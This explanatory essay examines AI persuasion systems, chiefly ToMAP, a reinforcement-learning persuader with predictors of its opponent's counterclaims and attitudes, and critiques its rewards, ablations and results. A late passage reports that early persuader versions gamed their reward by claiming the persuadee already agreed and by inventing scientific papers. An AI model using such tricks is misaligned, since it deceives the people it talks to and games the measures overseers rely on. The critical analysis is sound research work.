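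*Machine Learning for Utility Prediction in Argument-Based Computational Persuasion* (Donadello, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of why the extra layer can matter. A system is trying to persuade a user to eat less red meat. At one point the user chooses between two lines of conversation. On the first, the system can end by recommending either white meat, which is worth 4 to the system and 7 to the user, or fish, which is worth 6 to the system and 4 to the user. The second ends with a suggestion worth 3 to the system and 6 to the user.

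If the user takes the first line, the system will recommend fish because that suits it better. If she expects this, she takes the second line, which gives her 6 instead of 4. Both sides would have preferred white meat to this outcome, but she can't rely on the system to stop there. So the system's prediction of her choice depends on what she expects it to do next.

Donadello and colleagues also address the problem that people tire of answering questions. Their program sorts earlier users into groups with similar tastes and learns which few questions best tell the groups apart. In their example, a new user rates only white meat and fish, and the program fills in her other preferences with her group's averages. They tested the method on simulated users and in a case study on healthy eating. It did better when the program could choose the questions than when it had to use a fixed set.

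### When the model is wrong

The model of Hadoux and colleagues is very sensitive to errors around the middle of the scale. In the driving-charge example, if a resident believes the promise of express buses at 0.51, the model predicts that she will end with a belief in the charge of about 0.64. If she believes the promise at 0.49, the prediction is 0.08. An error of 0.02 is easily possible when her belief is estimated from other people's slider ratings. The system reduces the problem by drawing many random values from the belief curves and averaging over them, but this doesn't help if the resident is unlike the raters.

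A wrong model can also be worse than no model. Black and Hunter studied persuaders that stop talking when, according to their model, they cannot succeed, and proved several results about when stopping makes them miss a success. If the person's real position is among the persuader's initial hypotheses, a persuader that uses its model succeeds in exactly the same conversations as one that ignores its model and keeps going. Its only advantage is that it gives up sooner on hopeless ones. If the real position is missing, as in the earlier example of the driving charge, the persuader that uses its model can give up too soon, and careful updating can make this worse. In one of Black and Hunter's examples, a persuader that discards hypotheses gives up, while a cruder one that keeps them all succeeds.

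These results apply to persuaders that state their beliefs in a fixed order and use the model only to decide when to stop. A persuader that also used the model to choose what to say could do better. But the proof shows a danger for any system that treats its list of hypotheses as complete.

One remedy is to reduce the weight of a hypothesis without deleting it. Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2024), in *Approximating Human Models During Argumentation-based Dialogues*, initially give every possible combination of beliefs the same probability. Suppose the two beliefs are that the money from the driving charge goes to buses and that disabled drivers pay nothing. Each of the four combinations then starts with a probability of 0.25. The official argues that both beliefs are true, and the resident says how much she trusts the argument. If her answer converts to a probability of 0.62, the combination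 in which both are true rises to that value, and the other three share the remaining 0.38.

Unless a person reports complete trust or none, every combination keeps some probability, which later answers can raise again. The drawback is that the number of combinations grows quickly, with twenty yes-or-no beliefs producing more than a million. The method also depends on people reporting their own trust and certainty. Tang and colleagues designed it for systems that explain their decisions, so their results do not show that it would make a persuader more successful.

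### The work behind each graph

Hadoux and colleagues needed ratings, tags and rankings from more than 1,600 people before their system could discuss student fees with anyone. A system for the driving charge could reuse the search program and the update rules, but its developers would have to collect the arguments, beliefs and concerns again. Kraus reports that her own agents, including those for negotiation, also required new data and further adjustment for each new setting.

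Despite this preparation, in 15 per cent of conversations with the full system and 18 per cent of those with the random one, the participant disagreed with a statement for a reason that was not on the menu. The chatbot had no way to obtain that reason or respond to it. This is the most important kind of brittleness in a fixed graph, because the system fails whenever a person thinks of a reason that its designers did not.

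The menu may also have made the chatbot less persuasive by showing participants objections to its position that they might never have considered. In Weston's civil defence experiment, a message that answered an unfamiliar objection was less persuasive than one that left it out. Both versions of the fees chatbot used menus, so this would not explain the difference between them, but it could be one reason why neither changed people's views much.

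Letting people type freely means they don't have to choose replies from a menu, but Chalaguine and Hunter's bot still used general arguments for more than half of what it said. Hadoux and colleagues assumed that a person's concerns stay the same throughout the conversation, although an official might well persuade a resident to care more about clean air. ToMAP doesn't need a graph for each topic because it uses a language model to list the objections and a trained component to estimate the person's attitude to each.

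## How ToMAP predicts counterclaims and attitudes

ToMAP (Theory of Mind Augmented Persuader) is a language model that receives predictions about its opponent before it generates each argument. Han and colleagues first described it in May 2025 and published it at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026.

The persuader starts from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a freely available model that is small by current standards, with about three billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). The counterclaim predictor is the same language model with a different prompt. The attitude predictor is a separate program built on a text encoder.

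### Two language models in conversation

The persuadee is also a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct during training. The prompts name the persuader Alice and the persuadee Bob so that each model can distinguish its own turns from the other's. Alice is instructed to make arguments that will bring Bob to support the target claim completely, and never to switch sides. Bob is instructed to give a sensible assessment that takes into account the quality of Alice's arguments. Bob's prompt also has it start out opposed to the claim, to leave room for persuasion.

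The roughly 18,200 training claims come from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind.

Alice speaks first, and in the main set-up each side takes three turns. In each turn, the model first reviews the conversation and plans its next move in a private passage, then writes its argument, which is all that the other side sees. The argument is limited to 200 tokens (words or pieces of words). Both models are also prompted not to repeat or paraphrase their earlier arguments. A fixed exchange of greetings comes before the first argument so that the prompt has the same format at every stage.

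### Asking about a claim and its opposite

After each of Bob's turns, the software asks Bob in a separate prompt to choose one of five answers to a statement, from "Disagree" to "Agree". It does this for the target claim *Q* and for its opposite, ¬*Q*, and combines the two scores *s'*, each from 0 to 4, in the agreement formula given earlier, here in symbols:

S = 0.5 + (s'(Q) − s'(¬Q)) / 8

The second question guards against a persuadee that agrees with everything. If Bob answers "Agree" to both "the city should bring in the charge" and "the city should not bring in the charge", the first answer alone would count as complete success. With both answers, the two scores of 4 cancel out and the formula gives a neutral 0.5. The formula's results for a claim and its opposite always add up to 1.

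A persuadee that is neutral about both statements also scores 0.5, so a persuader that moved Bob from neutral on both to agreement with both would get no credit. That seems right for a measure of persuasion, but it means a score of 0.5 can indicate either indecision or confusion.

### Listing the objections

To find counterclaims, Han and colleagues have the persuader model argue for the other side. They prompt the model with the opposite of the target claim and ask why another debater would support it. The model writes out its thinking, then lists ten reasons, with the most persuasive first. Each reason must be a single sentence that makes one point, directly supports the opposite claim, differs from the others and makes sense by itself.

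For the driving charge, the prompt would ask for reasons to believe the city should not introduce it, and the list might include the familiar points about low wages, shops and the slow bus.

ToMAP uses only three of the ten reasons. Han and colleagues say in the notes to their code that training did not seem to change which counterclaims the model predicted, so they generated all the lists in advance. Each list depends only on the topic, so the persuader's prompt contains the same three objections for every persuadee who discusses that topic. The list also stays the same throughout the conversation. If Bob raises a fourth objection, the persuader can reply to it but gets no estimate of how firmly Bob holds it.

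The prompt also limits objections to reasons to oppose the charge, which count directly against the target claim. A resident could instead attack one of the official's arguments, for example by pointing out that his traffic forecast relies on old figures. Objections like that depend on what the official has said, so a list written before the conversation can't include them. An argument graph would represent them as attacks on a particular argument.

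### Checking the list against the persuadee's own claims

Han and colleagues tested whether the persuader's list is a fair substitute for a persuadee's own. They asked the persuader and three persuadee models (Qwen2.5-7B, LLaMa-3.1-8B and Phi-4) to each write three claims supporting every topic in a test set.

The next step was to compare the lists by meaning. A text encoder called BGE-M3 turned each claim into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

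similarity = (A · B) / (|A| |B|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Two lists of three claims can be paired in six ways, and Han and colleagues used the pairing with the highest total similarity. The average similarity was between 73.7 and 74.7 per cent, depending on the persuadee.

The 74 per cent figure is hard to interpret because Han and colleagues give no comparison figure for unrelated claims, or for claims on the same topic that make different points. Choosing the best pairing also raises the number. In its documentation for the encoder, BGE-M3, the Beijing institute BAAI gives an example in which two matching pairs of short texts have similarities of 0.63 and 0.68, and the mismatched pairs about 0.35. The encoder can therefore give texts that don't match a score well above zero, but one example isn't a baseline.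 Other encoders can't supply one either. *Calibrated Similarity for Reliable Geometric Analysis of Embedding Spaces* (2026) cites a review's warning that a similarity threshold learned for one model need not suit another.

A high score may also reflect the topic more than the point being made. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) tested how well three encoders could retrieve arguments that supported a claim, or arguments that attacked it. The encoders matched the topic well but largely failed to distinguish support from attack. In one test, 39.7 per cent of the arguments that even the best encoder retrieved concerned the right claim but took the wrong side. The study included BGE-Large, which is related to ToMAP's encoder, BGE-M3, but did not test BGE-M3 itself. If BGE-M3 has the same weakness, two claims about the driving charge could score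 high merely because they share that topic.

In the example that Han and colleagues print, the persuader's points and Phi-4's only partly overlap. On the claim that anti-discrimination laws are essential, both wrote that such laws deter discrimination, but the persuader also mentioned social cohesion, while Phi-4 mentioned training programmes inside organisations. A reply to one of those last two points would not answer the other.

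Even a perfect match would show only that two language models give similar answers to the same request, not that a persuadee raises these points when it argues. Han and colleagues could have tested this more directly by counting how many of the objections in their thousands of conversations were on the list.

### One prompt or several

The counterclaim predictor uses one prompt for both reasoning and listing counterclaims. A designer could also split this work among several prompts. *LLM DEBATE OPPONENT* (Ozaki, Nakagawa et al., 2025) compared the two approaches on 100 debate topics. Its models had to rebut an argument they were given, so the task did not involve predicting objections.

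The fullest multi-prompt version had three steps. The model first listed the argument's stated and unstated premises. It then chose one to attack, preferably one that the argument depended on but supported poorly. Finally, it wrote the counterargument. The one-step version put the same instructions in a single prompt. Ozaki and colleagues also tested two simpler methods in both forms. These methods considered only stated premises, and one gave no criteria for choosing among them. GPT-4o judged the results, and the table shows how often the one-step version won.

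| Method | Attacked a more critical premise | Attacked a more implicit premise | Stronger overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated and unstated premises, with criteria | 61% | 73% | 65% |
| Stated premises, with criteria | 68% | 75% | 56% |
| Stated premises, no criteria | 68% | 78% | 49% |

The one-step version won eight of the nine comparisons, and the ninth was almost a tie. Ozaki and colleagues suggest that a mistake in an early step carries over into later ones, and that choosing the right premise is hard. In their earlier research, experts accepted 79 per cent of the premises that GPT-4 labelled as good targets, compared with 62 per cent for a simple baseline. A request for a counterargument that didn't mention premises also ranked above all three multi-step methods for overall strength, but below the fullest one-step method, so analysing premises seems to help if the model does it while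 writing.

These rankings are not very reliable. Human debate experts agreed only weakly with each other about the order, scoring 0.30 to 0.36 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, and GPT-4o agreed with them even less.

The finding supports the way ToMAP makes its list but raises the concern that errors could pass from one component to the next. An implausible objection will still get an attitude score and a place in the persuader's prompt. The persuader may avoid using it, because it receives three objections and can choose among them while planning its argument. It also trains with the imperfect predictions in its prompt, so it may learn how far to rely on them, whereas the models that Ozaki and colleagues tested had only their instructions.

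### Estimating how firmly the persuadee holds each objection

The list of counterclaims is the same for everyone, so only the attitude predictor adapts the forecast to a particular persuadee. Han and colleagues first prompted a language model to estimate attitudes, but the results were poor, so they trained a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories.

The BGE-M3 encoder turns the conversation so far into one vector and the counterclaim into another. The classifier joins the two vectors end to end and feeds them into a small neural network, which outputs one of the five attitudes. The network has three intermediate layers, with 1,024, 256 and 64 units, and about four million parameters in total. Han and colleagues trained only this network and left the encoder's roughly half a billion parameters unchanged. They trained it for 20 passes through the data at a learning rate of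 0.0005, using cross-entropy, the standard measure of error for classifiers, and kept the version that did best on a separate validation set.

The training data came from conversations in which a persuader without predictions was learning to persuade Qwen2.5-7B. After each of the persuadee's turns, Han and colleagues asked it for its attitude to the target claim, the opposite claim, and three related claims on each side. This made eight questions per turn, or 24 in a conversation of three turns each. Some attitudes were much more common than others, so Han and colleagues discarded examples of the common ones until all five attitudes were equally frequent. This left about 25,300 examples for training, 3,800 for validation and 4,100 for testing.

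Anyone rebuilding ToMAP therefore has to train two persuaders. The first trains without predictions, and its conversations become the classifier's training data. The second starts again from the original language model and trains with the predictions in its prompt.

The table compares the classifier with prompted language models. Exact match is the share of cases in which the method chose the persuadee's actual answer. Mean squared error is the average squared distance between the prediction and that answer, which gives large mistakes more weight. The figures for always answering "Neutral" are calculated on the assumption that all five answers are equally common in the test set.

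| Method | Exact match | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20% | 4.0 |
| Always answering "Neutral" | 20% | 2.0 |
| Prompting Qwen2.5-3B | 21.65% | 3.86 |
| Prompting GPT-4o | 39.69% | 2.27 |
| Trained classifier | 59.57% | 1.62 |

The classifier's accuracy is about three times chance and one and a half times GPT-4o's. The persuader's own base model, Qwen2.5-3B, is barely better than chance, so ToMAP needs a separate component for this task.

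The errors are less encouraging. Always answering "Neutral" gives a mean squared error of

(4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4) / 5 = 2

which is better than GPT-4o's and not far behind the classifier's. The classifier is wrong in about 40 per cent of cases, so the average squared error in those cases is

1.62 / 0.404 ≈ 4

This means a typical mistake is two steps on the five-point scale, the distance between "Partly disagree" and "Partly agree". GPT-4o's mistakes are about the same size, but it makes more of them. With three objections in the prompt, if the errors are independent, the chance that all three estimates are exactly right is about 0.6³, or 21 per cent. The persuader will usually have at least one wrong estimate, which can lead it to treat Bob as agreeing with an objection he disagrees with, or the reverse.

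The comparison with GPT-4o is also somewhat unequal. The classifier was trained on thousands of answers from the same persuadee, while GPT-4o had only the conversation and the claim. A fairer test would have given GPT-4o some examples of this persuadee's answers. GPT-4o is an old model by now, though forecasting a persuadee's state of mind remains difficult for newer ones. In *PerSo*, Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict the belief, emotion and intent in a Reddit user's next message after an attempt to persuade them. The best of three human participants did better than the strongest model.

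The encoder may be one reason the classifier isn't more accurate. It compresses a whole conversation into one vector, and if that vector mainly records the topic, little may remain about who agrees with what. Sparacino and colleagues found that encoders given further training confused supporting and attacking arguments far less often, but also retrieved more arguments that took the right side on the wrong topic. This evidence applies only indirectly to ToMAP, whose classifier doesn't use cosine similarity and may find information in the vectors that the similarity score misses.

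All the training examples came from conversations between one persuadee model and a persuader that had no predictions. The classifier's accuracy could fall below 60 per cent with another persuadee, which may express its doubts differently, or with ToMAP's own persuader, which may steer conversations in directions that were rare in the training examples. It could also fall below 60 per cent if the mix of attitudes changes, since the test set contained equal numbers of all five and real conversations did not.

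### Putting the predictions in the prompt

The software puts both predictions in the persuader's prompt, ahead of the conversation. In an example debate from Han and colleagues, Alice has argued that the office of US vice-president is expensive, and Bob has replied that it ensures a smooth transfer of power and gives the president support.

The prompt then lists claims that Bob might hold. One is that the vice-president is first in line to take over if the president dies, resigns or can't serve. This claim is followed by the estimate "Bob's agreement on this claim is 7/8". Another is that the vice-president presides over the Senate and can break a tie. The prompt includes a warning to Alice in capital letters not to accept these claims. Alice may refute them when necessary, and should make concise arguments that keep to a single point.

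Given the figure of 7/8, a persuader could attack the objection directly by proposing someone else as first in line, or it could conclude that Bob won't change his mind about the succession and talk about the cost instead. The prompt doesn't specify which is better, so the persuader has to learn this from the reward.

Han and colleagues don't explain why the prompt shows agreement out of 8 when the classifier's scores run from 0 to 4. The figure is probably a balanced score, since the formula for *S* changes in steps of one eighth. If Bob agrees with a claim (4) and partly disagrees with its opposite (1), *S* is 0.5 + 3/8 = 7/8. This is worth checking in the code before rebuilding the system, because it affects how many predictions the classifier has to make.

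The persuader never sees Bob's real answers in the standard version of ToMAP. Han and colleagues collect those answers to train the classifier and calculate the reward. After training, the system can argue without asking its opponent any questions. To adapt it to people in the same way, developers would need many conversations in which people stopped after every turn to rate a list of claims.

### Rewarding each turn

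The reward compares Bob's agreement before the persuader's turn with his agreement after his reply to it. Han and colleagues divide a gain by the amount of agreement still to be won, and a loss by the amount there was to lose:

reward for a gain = (S after − S before) / (1 − S before)

reward for a loss = (S after − S before) / S before

The result is always between −1 and 1.

| S before | S after | Calculation | Reward |
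|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | −0.125 / 0.25 | −0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.125 / 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | −0.25 / 0.75 | −0.33 |

On the Change My View topics, Qwen2.5-7B's agreement starts at about 0.25 on average, so the first two rows are typical of an opening turn. In the last two rows, Bob already mostly agrees, and a small gain earns a larger reward than a large gain did at the start. Han and colleagues chose this scheme because they consider it harder to raise agreement that is already high.

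The formula also affects how well risky arguments are rewarded. Suppose an argument is equally likely to raise or lower Bob's agreement by 0.125. If Bob starts at 0.25, the reward is either 0.17 or −0.5, which averages about −0.17. If he starts at 0.75, it is either 0.5 or −0.17, which averages about 0.17. The training should therefore favour safer arguments when the persuadee is hostile and bolder ones when the persuadee is friendly. Raising an objection that Bob has not mentioned is often risky in this way, as Weston's experiment with unfamiliar objections suggests.

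The reward formula divides zero by zero if Bob agrees completely both before and after the turn. Han and colleagues set the reward to zero for a special case of this kind, but they describe it as the one where agreement is 0 both times. The formula already gives zero there, so a reconstruction should instead apply the exception when agreement is 1 both times.

### Repetition, length and format

Han and colleagues found that the model tended to repeat its earlier turns instead of finding new arguments, which is understandable if an argument has just earned a reward. They therefore added a repetition penalty. The software measures *τ*, the overlap between the new argument and the earlier ones in runs of eight consecutive tokens, and applies

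repetition penalty = min(0, 0.1 − τ)

Overlap of up to 10 per cent costs nothing. An overlap of 30 per cent gives a penalty of −0.2.

A similar penalty applies to an argument of more than 200 tokens. It grows in proportion to the excess and stops at −0.5 when the argument reaches 300 tokens. An output in the required format earns 1 point, and another 0.25 for each of the four markers that open and close the private passage and the argument, provided that each marker appears exactly once. All these terms count for a tenth of their value:

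total = persuasion reward + 0.1 × (format + markers + repetition penalty + length penalty)

Suppose an argument raises Bob's agreement from 0.25 to 0.5, follows the format, overlaps by 30 per cent and runs to 260 tokens. Its total is

0.33 + 0.1 × (1 + 1 − 0.2 − 0.3) = 0.48

Without the repetition it would earn 0.50. So the penalty is mild, and even a word-for-word copy of an earlier turn would lose only 0.09. The penalty also applies only to repeated wording, so a persuader could avoid it by making the same point in different words, although the prompt forbids paraphrase too.

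The reward does not depend on whether the persuader uses the predictions, so training would favour ignoring them if that produced larger shifts in agreement.

### Why the training treats each turn separately

Han and colleagues found it difficult to optimise whole conversations directly, so they split them into single turns to make training more stable and efficient. The persuader receives the conversation so far, writes one argument, and gets a reward based on Bob's next answers. It would have trouble learning from a single reward at the end of the conversation, because it couldn't tell which arguments had worked. If Bob's agreement rose by 0.25 over three turns, the first argument might have caused the whole increase, or the third might have done harm.

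The algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common form of reinforcement learning that limits how far the model can move from a reference version of itself. In symbols, it maximises the average of

r − β × KL

where *r* is the total reward, KL measures how much the model's outputs now differ from those of the reference version, and *β* sets the strength of the limit. Without it, the model might drift into strange text that happens to move the persuadee's score.

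Because the conversation is split up, the persuader gets no reward for persuasion from a move that only helps later. An official might spend his first turn asking the resident what worries her about the charge. Her agreement would probably stay the same, so the question would go unrewarded even if her answer helped him later. The same is true of a concession that sets up a stronger argument. Hadoux and colleagues' system avoided this problem by simulating the rest of the conversation before each move, which it could do because its graph contained every argument either side might use.

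## How well ToMAP persuades and where it falls short

Han and colleagues compared three versions of the same small persuader: the original Qwen2.5-3B, one trained by reinforcement learning without predictions, and ToMAP. Comparing the first two shows the effect of training, and comparing the last two shows the effect of adding predictions. They also tested larger models, with no special training, under the same rules.

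The test claims came from Change My View (450 claims), Anthropic's persuasion dataset (75) and args.me, a collection of arguments from online debate sites (400). The training claims came only from Change My View. Each persuader argued with Qwen2.5-7B, the persuadee used in training, and with two new persuadees, LLaMa-3.1-8B and Phi-4. The table gives the average agreement shift, in percentage points, over the nine combinations of dataset and persuadee, with three turns a side.

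| Persuader | Average agreement shift |
|---|---|
| Original Qwen2.5-3B | 11.76 |
| GPT-4o | 12.54 |
| Reinforcement learning, no predictions | 14.60 |
| ToMAP | 17.48 |

Reinforcement learning alone improved on the original model by 24 per cent, and ToMAP improved on that result by another 20 per cent. The paper's text gives 17.78 and 26.14 per cent instead. Those percentages are probably left over from the 2025 version, since they fit its table, where reinforcement learning alone averaged 13.84. With the newer figures, training and predictions each add a little under three points.

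The agreement score moves in steps of 12.5 points, so the gain from predictions equals about one extra step in every four conversations. On average, the persuadees started at about 24 out of 100 and reached about 42 after talking with ToMAP, so they still leaned against the claim.

ToMAP's lead over GPT-4o is 39 per cent. In the 2025 version, two other large models came much closer to ToMAP. Gemma-3, with 27 billion parameters, averaged 17.27, and DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion, averaged 17.02. But a third of the settings used the persuadee that ToMAP had trained against. Without those settings, the 2025 figures put both models ahead, with averages of 19.9 for Gemma-3 and 19.8 for DeepSeek-R1. ToMAP's average of 16.6 is still impressive for a model with three billion parameters.

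### What the predictions contribute

Han and colleagues tested which parts of ToMAP matter by removing or replacing them one at a time (ablation), with Qwen2.5-7B as the persuadee.

The predictions did not help the original model, which had not been trained to use them. Adding them to its prompt changed its average shift from 8.44 to 8.18. Removing them from the trained ToMAP's prompt lowered its average shift to 14.47, about the level of plain reinforcement learning. This suggests that ToMAP uses the predictions, though some of the drop may have occurred because its training prompts always included them.

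Other tests kept the list of counterclaims but changed the attitudes attached to it.

| Attitudes in the prompt | Change My View | Anthropic | args.me | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (separately trained model) | 15.57 | 9.55 | 10.45 | 11.86 |
| Random | 21.63 | 14.66 | 17.17 | 17.82 |
| "Agree" for every objection | 21.69 | 16.14 | 16.55 | 18.13 |
| Predicted (standard ToMAP) | 23.01 | 15.82 | 18.75 | 19.19 |
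| True answers from the persuadee | 23.57 | 17.05 | 16.65 | 19.09 |

On Change My View, the persuader that had counterclaims but no attitudes did worse than plain reinforcement learning, which scored 17.42. But the persuader that received random attitudes (second row) scored six points more than the one that received none, even though random attitudes contain no information about the persuadee. This makes it hard to believe that the list of objections is useless and the attitudes produce all of the benefit, as the first result alone would suggest.

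Differences in training may explain this result. The persuader without attitudes was trained separately, while the other four rows come from a single trained model given different inputs. Reinforcement learning can produce a better or worse model by chance, and the three trials behind each score repeat the conversations but not the training. Practising with informative attitudes may also have taught ToMAP habits that still helped when the attitudes became meaningless.

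Comparisons within the single trained model are safer. It scored 14.47 with no predictions, 17.82 with the list of objections and random attitudes, and 19.19 with the list and predicted attitudes. The list therefore added about 3.4 points, and replacing random attitudes with predicted ones added about 1.4 more. The second gain wasn't uniform. On the Anthropic claims, the persuader did slightly better when its prompt said that the persuadee agreed with every objection than when it gave the predicted attitudes.

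This changes what the last two rows mean. The attitude predictor is right about 60 per cent of the time, and replacing its output with the persuadee's real answers made no difference on average. Han and colleagues take this to confirm that the predictor is reliable. But if random attitudes lower the result by only 1.4 points, the persuader can't be relying on attitudes very much, and a mediocre predictor would do almost as well as a perfect one in this test.

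There are other reasons why knowing the true attitudes might not help. ToMAP was trained on imperfect predictions, so it had no chance to learn how to use accurate ones. The "true" answers are also partly random, because the persuadee might choose a different option if asked again. A fairer test would compare a persuader trained on true attitudes with one trained on random ones.

A persuader can also do well without paying much attention to the other side's state of mind. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 was very effective at persuading people, even though it showed no human-like ability to reason about what others are thinking in a controlled task.

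Perhaps attitudes would be more useful if the system modelled how they affect each other. *Think Thrice Before You Speak* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier systems for treating mental states as independent. ToMAP's classifier scores each objection separately. If the resident in the driving-charge example learns that a faster bus is coming, she should also worry less about collecting her child on time, but nothing in ToMAP's design links the two estimates.

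### Unfamiliar persuadees

Han and colleagues claim that ToMAP generalises well to different persuadees. It beat plain reinforcement learning in 13 of 18 settings across two base models, but the version built on Qwen lost to plain reinforcement learning on all three topic sets when the persuadee was LLaMa.

The results against Phi-4 differ again, as do those from a further test with two larger persuadees. Each figure in this table is an average over the three topic sets.

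| Persuadee | Original model | Reinforcement learning, no predictions | ToMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 21.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 2.5 | 7.7 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.8 | 10.9 | 10.8 |

Averaging the individual scores over the two larger persuadees gives 3.67 for the original model, 9.27 for plain reinforcement learning and 11.44 for ToMAP. The paper prints averages of 3.33, 9.77 and 11.77, which don't match its own individual scores. ToMAP's advantage over plain reinforcement learning comes entirely from Qwen3-Next, since the two methods are level against GPT-4o-mini.

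Plain reinforcement learning was brittle because training against one persuadee made the model about five points worse at persuading Phi-4 than it had been before. ToMAP avoided that loss but gained only half a point over the original model.

The Qwen version of ToMAP clearly beat both the original model and plain reinforcement learning against only two persuadees, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-Next, which belong to the same model family as the persuader. A Qwen persuader may be better at listing objections that other Qwen models would raise. The attitude predictor was trained only on Qwen's answers, so it may also be less accurate with other persuadees. However, using random attitudes reduced persuasion too little for this to fully explain the weaker results.

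In one printed example, ToMAP argued to three persuadees that a $15 minimum wage will increase unemployment and hurt small businesses. Qwen's agreement rose by 37.5 points, Phi-4's did not change, and LLaMa's fell by 25. LLaMa had mentioned research, including work from the Federal Reserve, in which employment often did not fall after a minimum wage increase. ToMAP replied that inflation and global markets make it hard for small businesses to adjust. It had already brought up inflation in its previous turn, and it did not address the research.

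Qwen's large shift is also less impressive in the full conversation. By the end, its stated position was only that "raising the minimum wage abruptly could lead to undesired results", which is consistent with supporting the increase.

### Longer conversations

The best evidence that ToMAP is less brittle comes from extending the conversation to ten turns a side. Plain reinforcement learning, which trains the persuader without predictions, was ahead of the original model for the first three turns, but then its gains levelled off and partly disappeared, while ToMAP's continued to grow. By the tenth turn, ToMAP's agreement shift was 11.86 points larger than the original model's and 10.64 points larger than that of plain reinforcement learning, which had kept a lead of only about one point over the original model.

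This test changed the length of the conversation but used the same persuadee as in training, Qwen2.5-7B. ToMAP was already weaker against LLaMa over three turns, and the test doesn't show whether it would keep gaining against LLaMa over ten.

Less repetition may partly explain the steady gains. Late in training, the persuader without predictions repeated up to 12 per cent of its wording from one turn to the next, and the mild repetition penalty did little to reduce this. ToMAP's arguments stayed more varied. But so did those of the version that received counterclaims without attitudes, which was a much weaker persuader, so variety can't be the whole explanation. ToMAP's private planning passages grew longer during training, while its arguments stayed about the same length.

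ToMAP's reward after every turn may also help. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a persuader that is rewarded for changes in a simulated persuadee's beliefs during the conversation. This persuader won full acceptance 16.7 percentage points more often than the strongest persuader trained only on the final outcome.

An early mistake has more time to do damage in a long conversation. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Compounding Failures in Agentic Persuasion via Taxonomic Strategy Retrieval* (Ayromlou, Sehgal and Narayana, 2026) studied this in debates of up to 20 rounds, where a persuader tried to change the mind of an opponent defending a view taken from Change My View. After each round the opponent rated how convinced it was from 1 to 10, so the persuader didn't have to predict its attitude.

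In one debate, the opponent argued that swear words are harmless but admitted in the first round that it stopped its own children from swearing, to avoid school suspensions and visits from social services. A persuader with no extra help missed the contradiction. It focused on the word "harm" and lectured the opponent about stress hormones. The opponent easily dismissed this, but the persuader spent 18 rounds repeating itself and lost. The opponent's rating had risen to 6 and stayed there. The persuader knew the rating throughout but couldn't tell from it that it was arguing about the wrong thing.

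A second persuader followed a plan extracted from a debate between people on the same topic. It won, but it didn't reach the opponent's weak point until round 13, because the people in that debate had argued differently. A third chose a new plan every round by looking for the flaw in the opponent's latest argument. It used the admission about the children in round 3 and won after nine rounds.

Across all the test topics, a fixed plan was less of a disadvantage than this example suggests. As the persuader, Gemini Flash 3.0 won 83.7 per cent of debates with a fixed plan and 84.0 per cent with an updated one, compared with 69.5 per cent with no plan. Updating mattered more for the weaker Flash Lite 3.1, which won 75.5 per cent with a fixed plan and 81.5 per cent with an updated one. But Flash Lite did just as well with a catalogue of general debating advice as with updated plans, though it took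 slightly longer to win.

ToMAP updates its attitude predictions after every turn but keeps the same list of objections, so it partly resembles the persuader with the fixed plan. It is also a small model. The Flash Lite results suggest that rewriting the list during the conversation would be worth trying, especially in a ten-turn debate, where the persuadee has time to raise something new.

### Pre-emptive rebuttal and less welcome tactics

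If ToMAP works by anticipating objections, its arguments should contain more pre-emptive rebuttals than the original model's. Han and colleagues had GPT-4o label which of nine strategies each model used in its conversations. ToMAP's arguments contained more pre-emptive rebuttals, concessions and attempts to find common ground, and fewer rhetorical devices and appeals to what other people do.

This comparison leaves out a persuader trained with plain reinforcement learning, which might have developed the same habits without any predictions. The labels may also be misleading, because the prompt gave GPT-4o the persuader's private planning as well as its speech. ToMAP's planning is likely to discuss objections because its prompt lists them, so GPT-4o could have counted a pre-emptive rebuttal that appeared only in the planning.

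The label is also loose. In the example that Han and colleagues print, ToMAP argues that putting productivity above everything else can damage well-being. It first accepts that "Bob's arguments are valid", then says that workplaces often pursue productivity for profit. The annotation calls this a pre-emptive rebuttal, but the persuader is responding to something Bob has already said, which makes it an ordinary reply under the definition used here. The results therefore show that ToMAP takes more account of its opponent when it argues, but they provide little evidence of how often it answers an objection before hearing it.

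Early versions of the persuader also raised their scores without anticipating objections, by declaring that the persuadee already agreed, inventing scientific papers, or listing many points without developing any. Han and colleagues reduced these tricks by changing the prompts and the reward, but they describe the changes as heuristic solutions rather than fundamental safeguards. Any remaining tricks would count as persuasion in the results.

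### Nobody tried to persuade a person

The largest gap in the evidence is that every persuadee was a language model. Han and colleagues did ask human experts to judge 100 transcripts, and the experts' judgments matched the model's in 78 per cent of cases. Cohen's kappa was 0.725, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This supports the scoring method, because it suggests that when a persuadee reports that it has changed its position, a human reader of the conversation will usually agree.

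But the experts were reading someone else's conversation, including the persuadee's replies. If Bob writes that he now sees the problem with the minimum wage, an expert can tell that his view has shifted, whether or not the same arguments would have persuaded the expert.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) comes closer to answering it with data from Change My View, where people mark replies that have changed their view. The researchers paired 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful ones to the same posts. They then had eight language models play the person who wrote the post and judge each reply. The models disagreed with the real person in 41 to 46 per cent of cases, while random guessing would have been wrong half the time. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was between 0.079 and 0.178. GPT-4o-mini, one of the persuadees in ToMAP's later tests,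 had the lowest kappa.

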